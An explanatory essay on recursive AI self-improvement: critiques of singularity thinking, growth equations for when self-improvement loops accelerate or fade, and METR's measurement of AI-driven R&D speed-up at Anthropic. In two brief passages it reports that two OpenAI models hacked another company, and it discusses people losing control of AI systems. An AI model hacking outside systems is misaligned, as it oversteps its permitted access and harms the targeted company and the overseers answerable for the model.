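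The word "mirage" fits poorly now that Claude leads a sizable share of Anthropic's AI research, which requires a good deal of judgment. But Weyl and Lanier's political worry applies even if machines succeed. If machines can replace most human judgment, the few people who design them will have far more power than twentieth-century planners did.

### Libraries, markets and agents

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are mainly a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. It lists writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies as earlier examples of such technologies. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper and whose 2010 essay placed the singularity in the industrial revolution, describes language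 models as "a new form of information retrieval."

Farrell wrote in August 2025 that this view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side." He added, in a passage reprinted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), that even Sam Altman was toning down talk of AGI. Eleven months later, Altman was saying the singularity had arrived. Farrell and Shalizi still hold their view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

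Recent events fit poorly with the comparison to a library. An AI system that solves an open mathematical problem can't have retrieved the solution, because nobody had written it down. The two OpenAI models that hacked another company behaved much more like agents than like books, whatever their motives, if they had any.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is more convincing. A market consists entirely of human decisions, yet it produces prices that no one chose. An AI system might likewise depend on human contributions at every level and still do things nobody intended, so the comparison gives little reassurance to anyone worried about losing control.

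### Which "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. He quotes a technical survey by Chen (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." For example, people at a company might decide to trust a model's score on a set of programming tests as the signal, in place of an engineer's opinion of the code it writes.

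The "self" in "self-improvement" could mean at least two things. It could be the model, but a model that helps train its successor usually doesn't change, just as a teacher doesn't become a better mathematician by training a brilliant student. The company then replaces the old model. The self could also be the whole company, including its staff, chips and models. In that case, self-improvement is what Engelbart's laboratory was attempting in the 1960s, and people are part of what improves.

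Salvaggio is right that the word hides this choice. But the correction doesn't refute Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a machine having a self. "Machines designing their successors" would be a more accurate name for the process, but changing the name wouldn't affect its speed.

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. Like the critics who worry about groupthink, he thinks copies of one model need variety from somewhere else. This is a fair description of agents that write and judge their own essays, but it fits experiments less well. A training run can fail even when every copy of the model predicted it would work, so the result adds information that the copies didn't have.

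### A laboratory where AI does most of the research

Suppose AI systems at a laboratory propose the experiments, write the code, run the training and decide which results to pursue, while people approve the budget and read a weekly summary. No company has publicly shown that it works this way, but coding has already moved far in this direction. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool.

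In such a laboratory, the causal claim would still be true as history, because people built the first systems. No later event can change that, so we can't use it to predict what happens next. Whether each new round of improvement needs people would be a question of fact, and the answer could change. The laboratory might automate its software research completely while still relying on electricians, chip makers and miners. If robots took over those jobs too, the claim would be true only of the past.

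The explanatory claim would be harder to defend in the imagined laboratory, where people might still set the overall goal but machines would choose most of the designs. In November 2025, El Louadi argued that people had supplied every major new design of the previous three years, and that even when models took part in a loop of improvements, people defined both the goal and the range of possible changes. That may have been a fair account of 2025.

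Pinch and Bijker's method would still be useful there. A historian could ask who chose among the rival designs and what problem they thought they were solving. But some of the choices would be made by machines, using standards that came from training that people or earlier machines had designed. The historian would then need to investigate whether human groups still explained the results.

Researchers could find out by repeating the comparison between I. G. Farben and Du Pont with automated laboratories that have different owners, customers and laws. If the laboratories' machines differed in ways that matched what the owners wanted, human choices would still explain a lot. If the machines were much the same everywhere, the more likely explanation would be the mathematics of learning or habits that the AI researchers shared. The similar failures of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in Kirgis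 and colleagues' test are a small hint of convergence, although rival companies also copy one another's methods.

The moral claim survives full automation best, because people can be responsible for work they didn't do themselves. A company that hands its research to machines has decided to do so, and it decides again each day to let them continue. OpenAI is answerable for building and testing its models even if nobody there ordered them to hack another company.

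Hanna and Bender (2025) make the moral claim in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that executives present AGI as inevitable partly as "a means to avoid accountability" while collecting billions in private and public money. They also say that people define the term to suit themselves, citing a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied it to $100 billion in profits. They suggest responding to talk of AGI's promise or threat by asking which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

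That is a reasonable question to ask an executive who is raising money, but it doesn't fit everyone who expects superintelligence. Hanna and Bender include Yudkowsky among the believers, but he wants to stop companies from building it. The warning "these companies will lose control of their machines unless governments stop them" may be wrong, but unlike "superintelligence is coming," it identifies who is acting and who could act differently.

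### Human origin and human control

The fact that people made a technology doesn't mean they can control it, though people often assume it does. Someone who drops a match in dry grass has caused the fire, but a few minutes later may be unable to put it out. They are still to blame, and more so if they knew how dry the grass was.

The people who supply a laboratory with chips, electricity and money could stop a dangerous machine by cutting off those supplies, just as firefighters can clear the fuel ahead of a fire they can't put out directly. But they would have to notice the danger in time and agree to act, and a machine's dependence on thousands of people doesn't give any one of them much power over it.

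Ordinary technologies can also have results that nobody planned. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that the American military paid for much of the early work on tiny electronic components, but that it had originally preferred a different approach from the one that succeeded, the integrated circuit. Social groups can explain how a technology came about even if none of them controlled it.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner took seriously the old fear that technology has escaped human control, without supposing that machines have wills of their own. He argued that people build large technical systems to serve their goals, then change the goals to suit the systems, a process he called "reverse adaptation." In his reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the scientist's great failure was to abandon his creature and take no responsibility for its life among people.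 Managers who read only a weekly summary of what their machines are doing could make the same mistake.

In a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty," Winner complained that the social constructivists studied how technologies arise and ignored what those technologies do to people once they exist. He also asked who decides which social groups are "relevant," since people with no say in a design can easily be left out of its history. *The Social Construction of Technology* tries to correct a similar weakness by adding ideas from political economy and the study of organizations to Pinch and Bijker's approach.

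A technology can also create political demands. MacKenzie and Wajcman summarize Winner's suggestion that a society running on plutonium might need to watch its citizens much more closely to prevent theft. They note that this hadn't happened by 1999, but they think the general argument deserves attention. Automated AI research may create a demand for secrecy. Salvaggio reports that when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders who want to know which decisions people still make there therefore lack that evidence.

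Winner's 1993 complaint, that studies of how technologies originate neglect their effects, applies more strongly to studies of AI than to studies of the bicycle. A historian could explain the origin of the pneumatic tire and leave its effects to someone else, because bicycles play no part in designing later bicycles. In a self-improvement loop, one of a model's main effects is to help build the next model, so anyone who wants to explain the new model has to study what the old one did.

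## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

A technology that helps to improve itself doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet the chip industry still needed more researchers for each doubling. Whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, compared with how much harder the next one is. Economists and computer scientists have written equations for this comparison, and the main ones require only school algebra.

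### One equation, three outcomes

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, on a scale that starts at 1, and let dA/dt stand for the speed at which A rises, in units per year. A common model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here k sets the general pace and r sets the strength of the feedback. Whenever A doubles, its speed is multiplied by 2^r, which is 2 if r = 1, about 1.4 if r = 0.5, and about 2.8 if r = 1.5.

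Suppose k is 0.5 a year, so that A starts out rising by half a unit a year in all three cases. The curves stay close together for the first year and then separate:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | no finite value |

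Doubling times explain the difference. To go from 2 to 4, A has to rise twice as much as it did from 1 to 2. If r = 1, it also rises twice as fast, so every doubling takes about 1.4 years and growth is exponential. If r = 0.5, it rises only 1.4 times as fast, so successive doublings take 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 years. The loop fades in the sense that A never stops rising, but its growth rate falls from 50% a year at the start to 29% after three years.

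If r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. The first takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59, and the infinite series adds up to exactly four years. A therefore passes every finite limit before the four years are over, which is a finite-time singularity. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so r = 1 separates loops that fade from loops that speed up.

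A one-off speed-up of research changes k but not r. If k is ten times as large, A goes through the same values in a tenth of the time, and a fading loop still fades. But as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, people would get ten years of progress every year, which could be dangerous even though the shape of the curve hadn't changed.

### Where r comes from

The exponent r lumps together several facts about research. To separate them, recent work on AI starts from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones, a co-author of the study on ideas getting harder to find, published in 1995:

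dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas or spend time coordinating.

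The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of technology falls by a factor of 2^β each time technology doubles. In the chip industry, each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before, so β would be about 0.2 if researchers never duplicated any work.

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth always fades. Jones attributed the long run of steady growth to better technology, which had supported a growing population and therefore more researchers.

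AI offers another way to get more researchers. Suppose that AI systems can do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they run. Twice the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power it gives them. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) × A^(1+λ−β).

If the company buys no more chips, the part in brackets is constant and serves as k. The exponent is therefore r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β.

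With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.7 and progress fades, even though machines do all the research in both cases. In this model, automation alone isn't enough to produce an intelligence explosion, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the letter r differently, for the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In Jones's model with AI researchers, that number is λ/β. It passes 1 in the same cases as the exponent but has a different value. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.75. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence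 Explosion*, also works with ratios, because the level of technology has no natural units. Recording the square of A instead of A would change the exponent calculated from the same history, but not the ratio.

### Multiplying along a loop, adding across loops

AI development contains more than one loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws the loops as boxes joined by arrows and gives each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

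Suppose that a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms makes AI systems 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.3%. Multiplying these two elasticities shows that a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6% through its effect on capability.

Efficiency also affects discovery directly, whoever does the research, because past discoveries help researchers make new ones but leave fewer easy ones to find. Suppose the elasticity of this second loop is 0.5. Both effects happen at once, so we add this to the first loop's 0.6 to get a total of 1.1.

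Acceleration sustains itself only if the total is more than one. The growth rate is new improvement divided by the improvement already achieved. With a total of 1.1, a 1% rise in the improvement already achieved raises new improvement by 1.1%, so the growth rate goes up without extra people or chips. If the direct effect were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.9, and growth would slow down even though AI would still be speeding up AI research.

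The formula r = 1 + λ − β is an example of this rule. The direct loop contributes 1 − β. The loop through AI researchers contributes 1 × λ, because a 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more researchers, who speed up discovery by λ%.

More capable AI can also earn money, which pays for more chips and data. The condition is more complicated when chips improve along with software, but a symmetrical example illustrates it. Suppose that a 1% gain in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip progress by 0.5%, and that a 1% gain in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Alone, each would fade, because a 1% gain speeds up its own progress by only 0.6%. But when both rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

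Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for an economy with many such connections. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. This is much less automation than people usually imagine in a runaway economy, though the result depends on the trends continuing.

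Forethought gives rough odds, based on judgment rather than measurement, that each of its three loops could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest loop but gets the highest odds. One likely reason is that a company can double its chip output by building a second, identical factory, without needing a new idea.

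Elasticities can also change as the loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only one of two processes that training depends on. If each process uses half of the computing power, the total needed can never fall by more than half, however much AI improves that one process. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In cases like these, the total elasticity may be above one for a while and then drop, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others. While a spurt was happening, it would be hard to distinguish from the start of a runaway.

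### When one input runs short

The formula for r assumes that a company can always make good use of more AI researchers. But AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If a company had a million of them but only enough chips to test ten ideas a day, it would have little use for most of the researchers.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a company that is short of one input can get by with more of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much of the other the company adds. At zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

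Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a loop that runs on software alone. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

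They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two can replace each other. On this reading, σ is about 2.6, and a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop an explosion.

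Their second estimate assumes that larger models need larger experiments, so it replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the full size of its best models. This gives a σ of about −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

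The same history supports both answers because a unit of computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. If companies spent a larger share on computing even as it got cheaper, they must have been using it in place of people. But if they were paying for experiments that kept getting more expensive, they probably spent a larger share because they had no good alternative.

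The data are too weak to settle which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would hardly change the estimates. If the ratio varied, both could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of large experiments as constant. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, which is on the bottleneck side of the line.

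Much depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But this raises the number of experiments only once, so it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work, but that small experiments may reveal little about the largest models.

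Tasks that only people can do might hold research back in the same way. Tadepalli thinks the usual models hide this problem by representing all progress as a single number, A, as if enough weak researchers could always replace a brilliant one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

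Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the machines finish their own tasks quickly and then sit idle until people finish the rest. With improvements in capability alone, the company spreads the same amount of machine labor over more tasks.

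Research can keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the share of tasks that people have to do shrinks quickly enough. If people still have to do an essential 10% of the tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone. The limit rises to twenty times at 5% and a hundred times at 1%. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about acceleration in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

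### Why rounds matter

All these equations assume that progress is continuous, as if each tiny gain in AI went straight back into research. In practice the loop goes in rounds, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that this makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach.

Suppose progress follows the smooth equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. A then goes to infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose the loop runs in yearly rounds, each of which adds A² to A. A is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and more than three million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date, because it has been through a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. Bigger gains per round or shorter rounds can't change that, as long as rounds have some minimum length.

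A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time, the time one round takes, has to shrink toward zero fast enough. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to two years. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, because ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

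According to Ord's theorem, A reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gain in A grows without limit. If the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and adding 1 to A each time is enough.

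Ord illustrates this with the speed explosion, using a simplified version of an argument from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The doubling times of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years, so the explosion meets both conditions. But the eleventh doubling would take about 17 hours, and the twenty-first about a minute. In that minute, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

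Solomonoff's own model assumes that people spend a fixed amount each year on artificial computer scientists, and that the cost of computing halves every four years with the existing number of scientists, every two years with twice as many, and so on. The number of scientists then goes to infinity at a definite date for any level of spending. This takes about 11 years if people spend a tenth of the cost of a full artificial community each year, and about 21.5 years if they spend a hundredth, so cutting the budget by a factor of ten slightly less than doubles the wait.

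Progress is this hard to stop in the model because Solomonoff left out diminishing returns. In Jones's terms, he set λ to 1 and β to 0. He also didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He concluded only that the community of computer scientists could probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Ord likewise doubts that anyone working on such models expects capability to become infinite. They use the equations to describe part of the path, as biologists use exponential growth to describe a young population that will later run out of food.

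Suppose no doubling in Ord's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before. After that, computer speed doubles every three months, so it grows sixteenfold each year. There is no singularity, but by the end of year five computers are 512 times as fast as at the start.

Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. AI would first improve at the pace of human research, then speed up as machines took over more of the work. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a very fast exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

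Each round of self-improvement seems very likely to have a minimum length. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model takes only seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. The quick rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else improved.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but it never does if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Such a loop grows faster than exponentially whenever each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, which is why Ord considers very fast growth without a singularity the normal case. Rising growth rates therefore aren't a sign that a mathematical singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next,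 30% in the third and so on, it is about 310 times as high after a year as at the start, but it never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil himself doubted that there would be a singularity in this sense. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to A × log A. Under this equation, growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. He found it hard to see how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world."

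### What the models can't settle

The models don't settle what A should measure. When A is efficiency, the equations describe an explosion in the *amount* of AI labor, but the AI researchers may not become more intelligent. Ord considers this a lower bound on what could happen, because they could also work on making AI more intelligent. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI might keep improving at AI research while its other abilities lag, perhaps because they depend on data that the loop doesn't produce. The total elasticity could then be well above one without much effect on the economy.

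Some measures can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system goes from making a mistake on one task in a hundred to one in a thousand, and finally to none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate on it falls to 50%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn.

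We also can't learn from the models whether r stays constant. Even if it does, values near 1 are very hard to tell apart. With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.5, A after three years is 4.0 if r = 0.9, 4.5 if r = 1 and 5.1 if r = 1.1. Existing measures of AI capability are probably too rough to separate these cases. After ten years the values are 58, 148 and 1,024, and with r = 1.1 the singularity arrives in year 20.

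If r can change, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity, because the loop may later weaken or strengthen. A value above 1 is still some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, and Ord suggests also watching how r changes and how far companies can shorten their rounds. Falling elasticities would produce a growth spurt, but Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity between AI's capability and research has probably been rising. They write that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

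## What has been measured inside AI development

To measure how strong the self-improvement loop is today, researchers need figures that AI companies usually keep private. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which persuaded Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. It found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but what this means depends on what METR counted, what it compared and what caused the change.

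### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

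The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analyzing the data. When METR made other choices, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end implies hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The recorded scores for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be the misleading ones.

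Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection with wider, real-world ability is uncertain. The tests are also becoming less useful, because once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score can't show further improvement. The index could therefore miss some of the acceleration. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

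Whether AI progress looks like a single jump or a steeper trend depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. Once the newer internal models are included, that reading no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. The distinction matters because progress may return to its old rate after a jump, whereas a self-improvement loop should keep it fast.

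### What caused the speed-up

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

Epoch AI, the research organization behind the original index, points to another possible cause. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence that progress has sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The data fit best when reasoning models had their own trend, with a one-off jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep. People invented reasoning models, so a speed-up that came from them would not be AI improving itself. The timing weakens this explanation, because the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, about a year before the date at which METR divides its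 data. But METR's earlier period therefore includes some months of slower progress from before reasoning models, which makes the later pace look faster.

Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of what might hold back its research. The full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

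METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Readers have to take a lot on trust, although none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

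Anthropic's view was closer to METR's than its public statements implied. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the document, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

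The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and it matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it, and the company wrote in its stock market filing that it might reach it imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

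### Counting code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says output per person was flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could both suggest and run code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. That timing is decent evidence that AI caused the increase.

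Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so engineers have no obvious reason to pad their work.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Suppose, for example, that research output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do, so that it grows with the square root of each. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much research. But if each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, eight times the code counts as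 four times, and research output only doubles. If most of the extra code consists of small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, the gain could be much smaller.

Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's figures, which the company released as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

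The second figure is impressive, and this is the sort of work through which AI speeds up its own development. But the rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence of the models' skill than of the savings they bring. Engineers have presumably spent years speeding up the code for Anthropic's largest training runs, so a model would find much less waste there than in a test exercise, and the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its best models 52 times as fast.

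### How much faster researchers work

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it has to speed up the researchers by a good deal more than that. Cotra works out how much more:

1. A model's overall ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
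2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments don't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the gain, which makes it four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is about ten times.

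Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because they would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If labor counted for two-thirds of the work of finding better methods and experiments for one-third, a 2.5-fold improvement would require researchers to be about four times as productive, instead of about six. Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower than ten. The calculation also starts from a doubling caused by AI, so using METR's estimate of 1.4 instead would give a much smaller gain.

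There are reasons to think people misjudge how much AI helps them, which makes the agreement with the staff's twelve less reassuring. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

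METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and judged that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no." METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the model posed very little risk, but for other reasons.

Timing people at work should be more reliable than asking them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with software developers and found that using AI made their tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. It then ran another trial with newer tools. METR (2026) thinks developers had probably become faster by early 2026, but calls the new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. Some developers were also running several AI agents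 at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken.

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate gains in productivity. METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately about speed and about value to their team, because people who have AI tools take on extra tasks that the tools do well. An engineer might finish a set of charts in a tenth of the time, but if the charts weren't worth making before, research hasn't become ten times as productive.

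### Fifteen percent and nine percent

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's capability in points on the Epoch index. Because each point is harder to gain than the last, they calculate that a company needs about 15% more research effort per point to keep the same pace. The acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by more than that, without extra people or chips.

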